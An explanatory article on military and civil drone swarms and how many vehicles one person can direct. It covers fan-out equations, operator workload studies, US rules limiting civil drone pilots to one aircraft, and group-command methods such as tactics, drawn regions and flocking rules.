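# Drone swarms and the limits of human span of control

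## What is a drone swarm, and what does it mean for one person to control it?

A drone swarm is a group of uncrewed vehicles that coordinate with one another through software and that a person can task as a group. Most fly, but the term also covers vehicles that drive, float or dive. An operator is a person who directs one or more vehicles, and the operator of a whole swarm is the swarm commander. Armed forces want swarms to search large areas, guard perimeters and overwhelm air defences. They also want to do more with the people they have. According to RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, a commentary from a British defence institute, the British Army has several hundred trained tactical drone operators, probably less than half a per cent of the force. George Mason University's *The new art of herding robots* (2026) describes engineers working on how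 a single operator could manage an entire swarm of air and ground vehicles.

Much of the debate about swarms rests on a short argument. A person can direct only a few vehicles at once, but militaries want each person to direct dozens or hundreds, so machines must make most of the decisions, perhaps including the decision to use force. That conclusion depends heavily on what "direct" means. RUSI's commentary cites a 2007 study that predicted a person could reliably control no more than five vehicles, even with perfect autonomy, and adds that 100 is possible today. Better software probably explains some of that gap. The rest may arise because "control" can mean either steering five drones or sending off a hundred with one order, and a limit on the first does not necessarily apply to the second.

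Three numbers need to be kept separate: how many vehicles are in the air, how many of them one person can direct, and how many engagement decisions (decisions to use force against a particular target) one person can judge. *Swarm Robotics* (Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, 2020), a study for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, describes a case in which a person picks a target and authorises the swarm to attack it, and software then chooses which drones to send, based on how near they are and what they carry. In that case, one person might direct thirty drones but judge a single use of force. If the same person instead gave the swarm an area and a description of what to attack, there could be thirty uses of force to judge.

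### What people call a swarm

There is no agreed definition of a drone swarm. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli found some experts who would accept two vehicles as a swarm and others who wanted at least forty. GAO's *Drone Swarm Technologies* (2023), a briefing from the US Congress's audit office, sets the minimum at three, as does *Centralized Control Architecture for Mission-Critical Unmanned x Systems Swarms* (Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich, 2026), a paper from the German Aerospace Center. Coordination matters more than the number of vehicles, and at least four different things are called swarms.

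Many drones can attack together with a separate pilot flying each one. The pilots may talk by radio and time their runs, but each aircraft still occupies at least one person, and usually more. In Ukraine, drivers, communications specialists and bomb assemblers support each operator, according to RUSI's commentary.

A light show needs far fewer people. Intel flew 1,218 drones for the 2018 Winter Olympics, then a record, and Ekelhof and Persi Paoli put the decision-making autonomy of that display at zero per cent. Audronis and Abramovitz describe the usual method in *A New Air Traffic Control*, a drone-software company's report hosted on the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) website. The show's designers simulate the whole flight beforehand and load each drone with its own part. If a danger appears in mid-flight, the drones cannot avoid it by themselves. A light show is therefore good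 evidence that a thousand aircraft can keep time and position, but not that they could respond to an enemy. People have still been misled, and RUSI's commentary traces some of the visions of Chinese swarms over Taiwan to such displays.

In a salvo, a crew gives each weapon a route and a target, launches them all, and has little or nothing to do with them afterwards. If one weapon fails, no other takes over its target. Russia has sent salvos of hundreds of drones at Ukraine.

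In a true swarm, the vehicles divide up the work among themselves. If a commander orders a search of a valley, the drones exchange positions, split the ground, and cover the gap when one of them crashes. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli recount how planners asked for a flight plan for each drone in Perdix, a group of 103 small drones that the US Air Force tested. No such plans existed because the drones worked out their paths as they flew, so the planners had to learn to ask for a box of airspace instead.

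These four can look much alike from the ground or on video. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli concede that without access to the algorithms, it is hard to tell a swarm from a large group of drones that don't cooperate. RUSI's commentary instead calls most of what exists today "single operator, multi-platform", a useful label because it applies regardless of how the vehicles coordinate.

### Three levels of control

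A drone operator's job depends on how much of the flying the drone does itself. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* (Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues, 2016) uses a model proposed by Cummings and colleagues, which has three nested control loops. The innermost loop keeps the aircraft stable. The middle loop is navigation, which covers the waypoints to pass, when to arrive and which threats to avoid. The outermost loop covers the aircraft's mission and payload, including where to point its camera or weapon.

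Suppose an operator is looking for a lost hiker. With no automation at all, the operator holds the sticks, and most of the effort goes into not crashing. Cummings's model treats this inner loop as the most critical and the most expensive in attention. A second drone would be nearly impossible to add. *HECTOR* (2026), a paper on supervising fleets of robots, gives the general reason: remote steering scales badly because workload and delays grow with the fleet. (Workload is the demand that a task places on a person's attention, senses and body, compared with what the person can give.)

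With an autopilot, the operator places waypoints on a map instead of steering, and can look away for a while between them. If navigation is also automated, the operator marks the area to search and the places to avoid, then watches the camera pictures. One person can now manage several drones, and the main limit becomes how quickly they can review the pictures. Software can take over part of this work too, by flagging shapes that might be a hiker or sending a nearer drone for a second look. The operator then checks what the software has flagged, but has less say over what it doesn't flag. *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (2026), a study in which people herd a simulated swarm through a helper robot, makes the same point about interfaces: the level at which a person gives commands determines how much autonomy the robot has, and therefore the person's role.

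All three loops include checking that every aircraft is healthy. In an early experiment by Porat and colleagues, experienced military operators each watched five simulated aircraft, comparing 13 readings per aircraft with a paper checklist. Checking one aircraft took five minutes, and the operators found the work exhausting in under an hour. When the researchers marked each reading as normal, warning or fault and put all the aircraft on screen together, the time fell to two minutes. After further improvements, an experienced operator could monitor the health of up to 15 aircraft, but the same line of research found that an operator could run the missions and cameras of only three. Any figure for "drones per operator" should specify which of these jobs it counts.

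### In the loop and on the loop

In supervisory control, a person sets goals, watches and intervenes while a machine carries out the task. The two main forms are human in the loop, where the machine waits for a person's approval, and human on the loop, where it acts unless a person stops it. Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich apply these labels to single functions as well as to whole systems. The labels are more informative when applied to single functions, because a swarm could choose its own routes with a person on the loop and still wait for a person's approval before every engagement.

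The timing of human oversight matters as much. Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich follow Baum and Laux in distinguishing three ways of being on the loop. A person can watch continuously and step in at once. They can review the machine's work occasionally or afterwards, when a correction affects only what comes next. Or they can set limits before the machine starts, as the Perdix planners did with their box. Reviewing afterwards may be adequate for a search pattern, but for a missile it comes too late to save anyone.

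Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich think operations with grave consequences ideally need the continuous kind, but they acknowledge that people are bad at watching a screen on which nothing happens. The operator of a well-behaved swarm may do that for a long time before an emergency suddenly requires their full attention. Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich would rather give the operator an active part of the task than leave them only to monitor, though each active task uses attention that a larger swarm would need.

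### Where the coordination happens

A swarm needs a procedure for deciding which vehicle does what. In centralised coordination, one node collects information from all the vehicles and sends each its task. In decentralised coordination, the vehicles exchange information with their neighbours, or just sense them, and the group's behaviour arises from many local decisions. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli also describe a hierarchical version, in which "squad leader" drones pass on instructions. An enemy who destroys a central node can cripple the swarm, unless the designers have arranged for a drone to take over, for example the one with the lowest tail number. Squad leaders make the swarm more robust, but instructions take longer to reach every drone as the group grows.

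None of this determines how much a person decides. "Centralised" describes the location of the central node, which is normally a computer. The experts whom Ekelhof and Persi Paoli consulted thought that a group is arguably no longer a swarm if a human assigns tasks by hand.

A swarm's architecture affects what a person can see and change. Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich favour centralised designs for high-stakes work because the operator can deal with one node that has the whole picture. They call it virtually impossible to keep a human in the loop of a decentralised swarm. However, they based their comparison on high, medium and low ratings drawn from other literature and did not test it with operators. Some of the centralised design's ratings also depend on backup nodes and a robust network. Their claim about decentralised swarms seems too strong, since a commander who approves a target before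 the group divides up the attack is in the loop for the decision that matters most, even if nobody could follow the division itself. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli reject the idea that coordination between machines inevitably ends human control, though they admit that no general method links the rules in each robot to the behaviour of the group.

### Span of control among people

Span of control is the number of vehicles, or subordinates, that one person can direct at an acceptable standard. The term comes from human organisations. FEMA, the American emergency-management agency, defines it on a training page, *NIMS Management Characteristic*, as the number of subordinates who report directly to a supervisor, and recommends five. FEMA's *ICS Feature* allows three to seven. These figures are guidelines, and FEMA's *Lesson 3* says they vary with the type of incident, the task, the hazards and the distances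 involved. Military figures are similar. The abstract of an American study of military command, printed on a Walmart bookselling page, gives two to five units at the tactical level and notes that doctrine used the term without defining it.

Organisations work around the limit by adding layers of supervisors. Firehouse's *The Ten Command-ments of Intelligent & Safe Fireground Operations*, an article for fire officers, calculates that if no supervisor oversees more than five people, four layers allow one incident commander to direct 625 teams, or 1,875 firefighters if each team has three.

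A hierarchical swarm has the same layered structure, but its layers are filled by software instead of people. The people in each of the fire commander's layers can notice that an order no longer fits the fire, report back, and answer for what they do next. The swarm commander's reach grows with the number of decisions that machines make, rather than with the number of people making decisions, as the fire commander's does.

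A drone also differs from a human subordinate in how it takes an order. An officer told to "take that hill" uses training and common sense to work out the details. In 2020 Ekelhof and Persi Paoli thought it unreasonable to expect this of robots. A swarm could go to an area, look for red things and form a boundary around them, but only if programmers had defined "red thing" and "boundary". Software has become far better with language since then, so this difference has narrowed. The difference in responsibility has not narrowed in the same way, because a soldier can refuse an unlawful order and be tried for obeying one.

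In other respects drones are easier to direct than people. They need no encouragement, and a hundred copies of the same program can respond to the same command. So there is no good reason to apply the figure of five from fire crews to drones. Researchers use a separate measure for robots called fan-out, which is the number of robots one person can keep usefully active at once.

### One pilot, one drone

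American civil law currently sets the span of control at one drone. eCFR's *Part 107—Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2016), the federal rule for civil drones under 55 pounds, forbids a person to fly, or act as the responsible pilot for, more than one at a time. Under FAA guidance quoted by Rupprecht Law, a law firm, automation does not permit a person to operate several at once. Anyone who wants to fly a swarm needs a waiver, according to GAO's briefing.

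The rule shows one way of tying the number of drones to a pilot's authority over them, though it does not bind the armed forces. The same text makes the pilot directly responsible for the aircraft and the final authority over its operation, and requires that the pilot be able to direct it. Audronis and Abramovitz want the FAA to relax the limit. Their software holds each drone until the way ahead is clear, much as an air traffic controller would, and freezes all of them if the data links fail. They report no collisions in tests with up to six drones at a time, even with drones ten feet apart in a netted enclosure, but the company was testing its own product. Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that a separate rule, for routine flights beyond the pilot's sight, was still under federal review on 3 December 2026, four days before its deadline.

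### Four tests of authority

A hundred drones may respond to one person's command without that person controlling them in the sense that matters for law or blame. The stricter standard, tool-like authority, requires that people set the system's purpose, can foresee what a command will do, can stop it in time, and answer for the result.

A robot lawnmower normally passes all four tests. Its owner decides which lawn it should cut and lays a wire around the edge. Many mowers move more or less at random, so the owner cannot predict where the machine will be in ten minutes, but can predict that by the weekend the grass inside the wire will be short and the flowerbeds outside it untouched, which is enough foresight for the purpose. If the mower heads for a sleeping cat, the owner can press the stop button before it arrives. If the owner laid the wire badly and the mower damages the neighbour's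 tulips, the neighbour knows who is responsible. A machine can also fail one test and pass the others. If the stop button were on a web page that took a minute to load, the mower would fail on intervention but still pass on purpose, foresight and liability.

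## How many vehicles can one person direct individually?

Suppose an operator has to give every drone its orders separately. Each order costs the operator some attention and produces a spell of useful work from the drone, so the number of drones one person can run depends on how those two times compare. Olsen and Wood (2004), in *Fan-out*, gave this idea its standard form. Activity time is how long a robot makes useful progress after a command. Interaction time is how long a person must spend on one robot each time it needs attention. Then:

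fan-out = activity time ÷ interaction time

Suppose an operator never rests and spends 20 seconds on each command. That operator would give 180 commands an hour. If each command keeps a drone usefully busy for two minutes, those commands produce 360 drone-minutes of work, as much as six drones working continuously. Dividing the 120 seconds of work per command by the 20 seconds it takes to give one also yields six.

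A car stops making safe progress almost as soon as the driver stops attending to it, so its activity time is barely longer than its interaction time, and one person cannot drive two cars at once. A factory robot may need a day to set up and then run for months, so one technician can look after many.

Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, use a slightly different version. They start from neglect time, which is how long an operator can ignore a robot before its performance drops below some chosen threshold:

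fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

If the operator can ignore each drone for 100 seconds and needs 20 seconds to deal with one, the operator can serve five others before the first needs attention again, for a total of six drones. The two formulas agree as long as each drone keeps working while the operator attends to it. If it hovers and waits for orders instead, only five of the six are active at any moment.

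Crandall and colleagues also extend the idea to mixed teams, where the operator must be able to leave each robot for long enough to deal with all the others. One operator cannot handle a drone that needs attention every 30 seconds along with two others that take 20 seconds each, however long those two can be left alone.

All of this assumes the operator is busy every second. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite several studies in which performance fell significantly once operators were busy more than 70% of the time. With a 70% limit, the operator in the example could direct about four drones instead of six.

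### Why interactions get longer as the group grows

Olsen and Wood divide interaction time into four parts: looking over all the robots and selecting one, regaining the context of what that robot was doing, working out what it should do next, and giving the command. Only the last involves the mouse or keyboard, and they found it was a minor part of the total when people ran several robots.

Choosing which robot to attend to takes longer with more robots because the operator has more to look over. *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, by Olsen and Goodrich, discusses having software choose instead, using examples from building security. If the software shows each camera in turn, an intruder can slip past one door while the screen shows another. A system that shows whichever camera detects the most movement will often show swaying trees on a windy night. With robots, an alarm that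 goes off when a machine stops making progress might keep calling the operator back to one with a broken wheel, when the best decision is to abandon it.

Regaining context also gets harder. An operator using eight drones to search for a hiker has to remember which valley each one was in, what it had already covered, and why it turned back. If the drones are of different types, the operator must also remember what each can do. Olsen and Goodrich think regaining context probably contributes most to the upper limit on fan-out, however capable the robots are. Having software choose which drone the operator attends to next doesn't remove the problem and may make it worse, because the operator may not know why that drone needs help.

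The other two parts depend much less on the number of drones. Planning a route around a cliff is about as hard with ten drones as with two, and more autonomous drones can do some of the planning themselves.

Suppose, as an invented example, that an operator needs 10 seconds to plan and give a command, plus one second for every drone in the group to select a drone and regain context. Each command gives a drone 200 seconds of work. Testing the operator with one drone would give an interaction time of 11 seconds and a predicted fan-out of 18 drones. The real limit is 10, because each interaction takes 20 seconds when there are 10 drones.

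If engineers triple the activity time to 600 seconds, fan-out only doubles, to 20, because each interaction now takes 30 seconds. Reaching 30 drones would require 1,200 seconds. Under these assumptions, fan-out in large groups grows roughly with the square root of activity time, so better autonomy helps less and less unless designers also reduce the time needed to switch between drones. If selection and context time grew more slowly with the number of drones, fan-out would grow faster.

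### The maze races

Olsen and Wood tested their equation with simulated robots searching a maze. Players dragged a marker to show each robot where to go, and the robots had to touch every target as quickly as possible. Areas that no robot had visited stayed hidden. They tested three types of robot. A simple robot headed straight for its marker and stopped at the first obstacle. A bouncing robot slid around small obstacles but got stuck in dead ends. A planning robot could detect obstacles within a certain radius and find a path through them.

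The first players were paid students, some of whom didn't try very hard. Olsen and Wood therefore switched to races in which eight people at a time competed for cash prizes. Each player had ten targets to find and 18 robots, more than anyone was likely to manage. They measured fan-out as the average number of robots moving.

| Robot | Share of maze with obstacles | Mean fan-out | Mean activity time | Interaction effort |
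|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 35% | 1.46 | 4.36 | 3.06 |
| Bouncing | 35% | 2.94 | 7.82 | 2.77 |
| Planning | 35% | 5.11 | 14.42 | 2.88 |
| Simple | 22% | 1.84 | 4.99 | 2.88 |
| Bouncing | 22% | 3.36 | 11.36 | 3.38 |
| Planning | 22% | 9.09 | 24.18 | 2.69 |

Smarter robots and emptier mazes both raised fan-out, and together they raised it from about one and a half to nine. But when Olsen and Wood tripled the speed of the simple robots, fan-out fell from 2.54 to 0.89, so players could not keep even one robot moving all the time. Faster robots reach the next obstacle sooner and then need help.

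Olsen and Wood could not observe how long players spent thinking about each robot, so they calculated interaction effort, the last column, by dividing activity time by fan-out. Putting that number back into the equation has to give the right fan-out, so it cannot test the equation. The test was whether interaction effort stayed the same when the robots changed but the controls did not. In these two sets of races, the differences were not statistically significant, but with eight players in each set, a moderate difference could easily have gone undetected.

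Interaction effort is the average gap between commands. The average number of moving robots (fan-out) equals the rate at which the player gives commands multiplied by how long each command keeps a robot moving (activity time), so dividing activity time by fan-out gives that gap. In the races, people gave commands at about the same pace whichever robots they had. This supports the idea that human attention sets the limit, but the gap includes time players spent daydreaming as well as thinking.

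In other tests, interaction effort did not stay constant. Olsen and Wood reduced the resolution of the display so that players had to scroll around the maze. As expected, effort rose for every type of robot, but it rose by 46% for the simple robots and only about 25% for the others. Players with simple robots had a fan-out of 1.12, so they were practically steering one robot, and they spent their time entering commands instead of planning. Interaction effort showed a similar jump with the fastest simple robots.

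The bouncing robots gave the best evidence that interactions get longer in larger groups. As their speed rose fivefold, fan-out fell from 4.44 to 1.62 and effort fell from 3.51 to 2.53. Olsen and Wood attribute the drop in effort to players having fewer robots to monitor and switch between. That is plausible, but players may also have hurried because their robots kept stopping.

None of these robots could crash. Olsen and Wood expected people to trust real robots less, because real robots can fall into holes and run into each other, and this lower trust would shorten the robots' activity times.

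### Vehicles that have to wait

Two vehicles may need help at the same moment, a serious problem that an average can hide. Nickerson and Skiena (2005), in *Attention and Communication*, imagine one person overseeing three self-driving cars that can manage ordinary streets but need a remote driver at traffic circles. If the cars can pull over, each can wait until the driver is free. If traffic keeps them from stopping, two cars may reach circles together, and the only safe plan is to send the cars through the city one at a time. Nickerson and Skiena cite research by Scholtz and colleagues in which remote driving interventions lasted 161 seconds on average, a long time for a second car to go without a driver.

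Cummings and Mitchell put waiting into the equation:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If an aircraft can fly for 300 seconds without help and then needs 60 seconds of attention, the original formula allows six aircraft. If each one also waits an average of 90 seconds before the operator gets to it, the limit falls to three.

A vehicle can wait because the operator is busy with another one or has not noticed that it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell attribute the unnoticed waits to a loss of situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it, and anticipating what comes next. People can lose it when they are overloaded or bored.

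To measure these delays, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people each supervise four simulated aircraft on missions against enemy air defences. The aircraft flew themselves along planned routes, and the operators revised the plans as threats and targets changed. Three people used each of four planning aids. The first and most basic was a table of times, and the second was a visual timeline. The third was a timeline that also warned of busy periods ahead and suggested schedule changes. The fourth and most automated armed and fired the weapons unless the operator objected within 30 seconds.

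Dealing with an aircraft took 82 seconds on average. Waits in the queue averaged 35 seconds, but waits where the operator hadn't noticed that an aircraft needed attention averaged 264 seconds. Operators sometimes forgot to fire and left an aircraft circling, or let one fly into a danger area. When Cummings and Mitchell included the waits, the predicted number of aircraft per operator fell by 36% with the most automated planning aid and by up to 67% with the others.

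The version that suggested schedule changes was meant to reduce workload, but it became another thing for users to manage. They fixated on fixing the busy periods it predicted and neglected aircraft that needed immediate attention. Cummings and Mitchell concluded that these users were not effectively controlling even their four aircraft.

The exact percentages deserve little weight because only three people used each planning aid and the unnoticed waits varied enormously. Cummings and Mitchell counted a wait as unnoticed if an aircraft needed help while the operator was not clicking the mouse, so someone silently working out a new route might have looked the same as someone who had missed the problem. Still, unnoticed waits were so much longer than the others that misclassifying some of them would probably not change the main result.

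### The cost of switching between scenes

Politowicz, Chancey and colleagues (2023) point out in *MPATH (Measuring Performance for Autonomy Teaming with Humans) Ground Control Station* that a pilot on board can look out of the window and feel the aircraft move, while a remote operator depends on sensor readings and camera images that may arrive late or drop out. Each time operators switch to another vehicle, they have to work out its situation again from those images. Crandall and colleagues note that a neglected robot's performance can keep falling meanwhile, so the operator has to return to it before its performance drops to the minimum acceptable standard.

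Experiments by Porat and colleagues suggest that the number of separate scenes matters more than the number of aircraft. In the first, experienced operators followed a vehicle through a city using either one drone or a pair in which one drone positioned itself relative to the other. They kept the camera locked on the target 42% of the time with the pair and 31% with one drone. The second drone helped because it showed more of the same scene, and many operators used one camera for a wide view and the other for a close-up.

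Porat and colleagues then gave ten operators three drones and asked them to guard a building, follow any suspicious car that left it, and scan a shoreline. Seven of the ten quit before the four-minute scenarios were over. In a later experiment with four video feeds, operators working alone felt lost, and some ignored one of the drones. The comparison with following one car does not isolate the effect of switching, because these tasks were harder in other ways too. But it helps explain why the same line of research could put the limit at 15 aircraft for health checks and only three for missions and cameras.

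### Four, five, eight or twelve?

*Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) compares the largest numbers of vehicles that one person handled effectively in earlier experiments. Without much automation, an operator could manage one or two. With an autopilot, some navigation help, and software that proposed actions for the operator to approve, the number rose to four or five. It reached eight to twelve when software took over more of the navigation or could act unless the operator vetoed it.

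The figure of twelve came from Tomahawk cruise missiles, and the figure of eight from munitions that search an area for targets. Both fly one way at high speed, which leaves little time or fuel for a person to do more than choose goals. Redirecting twelve missiles is a different job from watching twelve cameras. The comparison also includes air traffic controllers, who handled eleven aircraft but had no missions or cameras to manage.

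The general trend is convincing, but the individual numbers are rough. All the experiments were simulations. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues had to estimate each system's level of automation afterwards, and most of the original researchers had relied on expert observers to judge whether performance was acceptable. In one experiment with combat drones, operators got used to accepting the software's proposals, which were usually right, and attacked more things that were not targets. Counting that performance as acceptable makes an operator's capacity look larger. The problem is much more serious when one person has a queue of real strikes to approve.

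A separate model described by Cummings, Bruni and colleagues explicitly defined performance as the total cost of fuel, missed targets and delays. It predicted that performance would get significantly worse beyond about five combat drones, and that the best number was between two and four. So even within one model, the most drones an operator can handle is higher than the number it makes sense to assign.

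More recent work by NASA's Langley Research Center and the Florida Institute of Technology also found signs that one person may struggle to supervise more than four aircraft. According to the magazine Aerospace America, the researchers flew five drones at once, but each supervisor monitored only one. They then simulated one person monitoring several drones and asked operators for their views. Operators who saw static mock-ups of a display with ten vehicles worried that they could not pay enough attention to everything. The researchers concluded that "scaling from 4 to 10 vehicles would fundamentally change the task" and would probably require a new interface.

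The evidence does not amount to a measured limit of four vehicles. The clearest statement that more than four would be a problem came from a consultant who had attended the NASA researchers' presentation. Michael Politowicz, one of the researchers, told a magazine that the answer depends on what the operator has to do, and that results for one type of operation may not apply to another.

The number of aircraft may sometimes have little effect on an operator's workload. *NASA Ames March meeting continues progress to integrate unmanned aircraft systems* (2025), a summary of a working-group meeting by the research company Aptima, describes one set of operations in which communication requirements caused most of the changes in workload and performance. An operator who must talk to controllers and colleagues all day could be overloaded with three drones, but might manage several more if someone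 else handled the radio.

### Better models and changing groups

Older models often overestimated how many robots one person could direct. In *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, a dissertation at the University of West Florida, Perkins (2025) attributes this to the concept of neglect time, which combines what a robot can do with what a person chooses to do. A drone might be able to search safely for ten minutes unattended, while a nervous operator checks it every two. Perkins measures these separately. The robot's capability sets a potential fan-out, and the match between that capability and the operator's habits determines the actual fan-out. In three experiments, this model predicted measured fan-out significantly better than the older ones.

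Olsen and Wood had run into the same problem two decades earlier. They initially measured neglect time by giving a robot a random goal and timing how long it ran without help. The results were far too high, because real players spotted dead ends early and redirected their robots, or set short goals because they did not trust the robots with longer ones. So Olsen and Wood switched to activity time, which stops at the player's next command. This change made the equation fit better, but it also hid whether a robot needed help or the operator only thought it did. That matters to anyone buying drones, because more autonomy will not increase fan-out if operators keep checking just as often.

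The size of a group can also change during a mission, as drones crash, run low on power or join from elsewhere. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) studied this with 34 participants in two online experiments. Participants watched seven-second clips of four to 24 simulated drones flying across a map. Partway through, one drone vanished, and they had to report its colour and rate their workload.

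Adding or removing two to four drones had little effect on accuracy but changed how hard the task felt. After a small increase, people generally rated their workload the same as or lower than when they had already been watching a group of the new size. After a small decrease, they tended to rate it the same or higher, as if some of the earlier strain remained. With changes of eight or more, these effects on workload faded, but accuracy fell after increases and improved after decreases.

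Hunt and colleagues think that a large change shocks people into a mental reset. Some participants described sudden increases as stressful, but larger jumps moved workload ratings closer to their usual level for that group size, whereas Hunt and colleagues had predicted they would move further away. The finding about accuracy is probably more useful to a designer, since it suggests that an operator who copes with 20 drones might struggle for a while if the number suddenly jumps from eight to 20. Even that is tentative, because participants only had to spot a missing drone, which software could usually do, and never had to give orders.

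### Why no single number is the human limit

In the maze races, players with the same controls had average fan-outs ranging from 0.89 to 9.09. Fan-out was higher because the robots were smarter or slower, or the maze had fewer obstacles, not because human attention had changed. A report that one person can control five drones therefore describes a particular combination of person, drone, task and interface.

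The number of vehicles one person can direct also depends on the performance required. Crandall and colleagues show that demanding better average performance from each robot shortens the time it can be left alone (its neglect time), and so reduces the number one person can manage. An army could double its official span of control by accepting more missed targets. It could also raise the number by flying its drones more slowly. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a slower robot takes longer to reach the next place where it needs help, so an operator can neglect it for longer, even if the whole search takes more time. Directing more drones is only worthwhile if the group also gets more done.

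A more stable limit underlies these numbers. Cummings and Mitchell treat people as able to solve only one complex problem at a time, although they can switch quickly between problems. The number of vehicles one person can direct then depends on how often each vehicle has a problem, how long the problem takes to understand and solve, and what happens if it has to wait. Twenty drones that each need help once an hour may be easier to run than three that each need it every minute. But the hourly average is of little use if a storm hits all twenty at once and gives the operator twenty problems to solve.

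The equations also assume that the robots are independent, which Crandall and colleagues define as meaning that no robot can do another's job and none depends on another's performance. A true swarm meets neither condition. If a drone fails and its neighbours cover the gap, the operator may not need to do anything. The operator can also set the whole group to work with one order. This allowed researchers to attempt to put one person in charge of a hundred robots. Perkins found that commanding robots in groups was necessary for large numbers, but that it measurably reduced the operator's ability to see what each robot was doing and to direct it.

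## How can one command move a hundred vehicles?

A group order saves more time as the group gets larger. Suppose an order to one drone takes 10 seconds. Ordering a hundred drones one after another takes 1,000 seconds, or nearly 17 minutes, and the first drone may finish its task before the last one starts. An order to the whole group might take 20 seconds, because the operator has to mark an area as well as choose a task. That is longer than it takes to order one drone and the same as ordering two, but it is fifty times as fast as ordering a hundred individually.

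*From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023) uses notation from computer science to describe how an operator's effort grows with the number of vehicles, n. When the vehicles work independently, effort is O(n), meaning it grows in proportion to n. When their tasks depend on one another, it grows faster. If two robots push a box by its corners, for example, the operator has to switch repeatedly between them to keep the box straight. When one command addresses the group, effort approaches O(1), meaning it stays about the same however large the group is.

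When tasks depend on one another, the operator's workload can grow much faster than the number of drones. A hundred drones form 4,950 pairs. If the operator also spent one second on each pair, to make sure the two wouldn't collide or search the same street, the whole job would take about 99 minutes. With two hundred drones, it would take about six hours. No real operator would check every pair, but someone or something has to prevent collisions, and a group command saves time only if software does it.

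The 20-second figure also applies only when the operator has one job for the whole swarm. Ten groups with ten different jobs need ten commands, so the operator's effort grows with the number of jobs instead of the number of vehicles.

### One command, step by step

Taranta and colleagues describe RISE, a system that the defence company Northrop Grumman built for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and tried out in field exercises. Its operators use tactics, which are prepared group behaviours, much as a sports captain calls a play that the team already knows.

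To have aircraft search a few streets, the operator draws a boundary around the streets on a map and then draws a circle, the gesture for a tactic called "overhead scan". The software recognises the circle and replaces it with an icon. Clicking the icon opens settings for altitude, spacing and the number of aircraft, which is five by default. If several areas are marked, the software uses the one closest to the icon. Because the operator doesn't name the area, as they would by radio, a carelessly placed circle could send the aircraft to the wrong one. The operator can correct this by dragging the icon.

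The software then divides the area into smaller regions and creates a job for each, whereas a person with a map used to decide who searched which street.

Next, the software announces the jobs over the radio network, and each vehicle replies with a bid. The bid is a score based on the job, the vehicle's distance from it, its battery, its health and a few other factors. A central program compares the bids and assigns the work. A person used to make this choice by asking which aircraft was nearby, suitable and ready. The operator can still narrow the choice by drawing a loop around certain vehicles so that only those bid, as Williamson, Taranta and colleagues (2023) explain in *Command and Control of a Large Scale Swarm Using Natural Human Interfaces*. Northrop Grumman's engineers preferred a central auction partly because it makes clear which vehicles will take which jobs, and partly because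 it reduces radio traffic.

Each aircraft then plans its own path and avoids obstacles, which used to be the pilot's job. Other programs run on board at the same time and can interrupt the flight. Taranta and colleagues give the example of one that recognises an inescapable danger and engages the threat. An operator who had ordered only a scan might not expect that decision to engage.

Batteries run out during a long search, so somebody has to decide which aircraft return and which replace them. RISE accounts for battery life when it assigns jobs, but in its field exercises people on the ground still had to recover vehicles and prepare them to fly again. In *The Design Challenges of Drone Swarm Control*, Saffre, Hildmann and Karvonen (2021) imagine a swarm that manages this rotation itself on patrols lasting hours or days. The swarm would have to balance recharging against visiting every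 part of the area regularly, and they think this would need much more complex software than flying in formation.

The operator can also draw a link between two tactics so that the second starts only if the first succeeds. Other symbols make a tactic start if an earlier one fails, or only when several have succeeded. This saves time during the mission, but the operator must choose the next step before seeing how the first one went.

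### Regions, leaders and settings

Tactics work best for jobs somebody thought of in advance. Drawing a region can be more flexible. *Ergodic Specifications for Flexible Swarm Control* (Prabhakar, Abraham and colleagues, 2020) describes a system in which the operator double-taps a tablet, shades part of a map, and double-taps again. The software converts the shading into weights, and the robots try to spend time in each place in proportion to its weight. A field with three times the weight of another should get three times as much of their time.

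In the system built by Prabhakar and colleagues, every robot is responsible for the whole area rather than its own piece of it. Each robot plans its own route and shares information about where the group has been. If one loses contact, it keeps covering the area by itself. The operator can say how much attention a place should get, but not which robot will be there at a given time. These weights can also change as robots find things, so that the group gathers around a valuable object or avoids a device that disables robots. The computing each robot needs doesn't grow with the size of the group, but the outdoor test used four rovers, so it can't show whether an operator could follow what a hundred were doing.

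Saffre and colleagues suggest that an operator could also steer a lead vehicle while the other drones follow and spread out around it. The leader could be a crewed aircraft. They consider this method more useful for short manoeuvres, and drawn regions more useful for longer missions.

Finally, the operator can change a setting for the whole group, such as its speed or the distance between drones. This takes only one command, but the drones can overshoot the new setting. Saffre and colleagues give the example of two drones that hover 100 metres apart and receive an order to close to 50. They accelerate at 10 metres per second squared, reach a speed of 10 metres per second, and start braking only when they are 50 metres apart. By the time they stop, they are 40 metres apart. They then back away, overshoot again, and keep swinging between 40 and 60 metres. Halving the acceleration widens the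 swing to between 30 and 70 metres, because the drones take longer to stop.

### The rules beneath a flock

Drones in a flock don't need individual destinations to move together. Brown, Goodrich and colleagues (2016), in *Two Invariants of Human-Swarm Interaction*, use a model in which each robot follows three rules:

- move away from neighbours that are too close (repulsion);
- turn to match the direction of neighbours within a certain distance (orientation);
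- move towards the neighbours it can detect (attraction).

Each rule gives the robot an arrow pointing in some direction. The robot adds the three arrows together and turns towards the result:

desired direction = repulsion + orientation + attraction

The repulsion arrow gets longer as neighbours get closer, while the other two have a fixed length. A robot about to hit its neighbour therefore mostly turns away, and one with plenty of room mostly follows the others. The robots can detect one another's position and direction but don't exchange messages.

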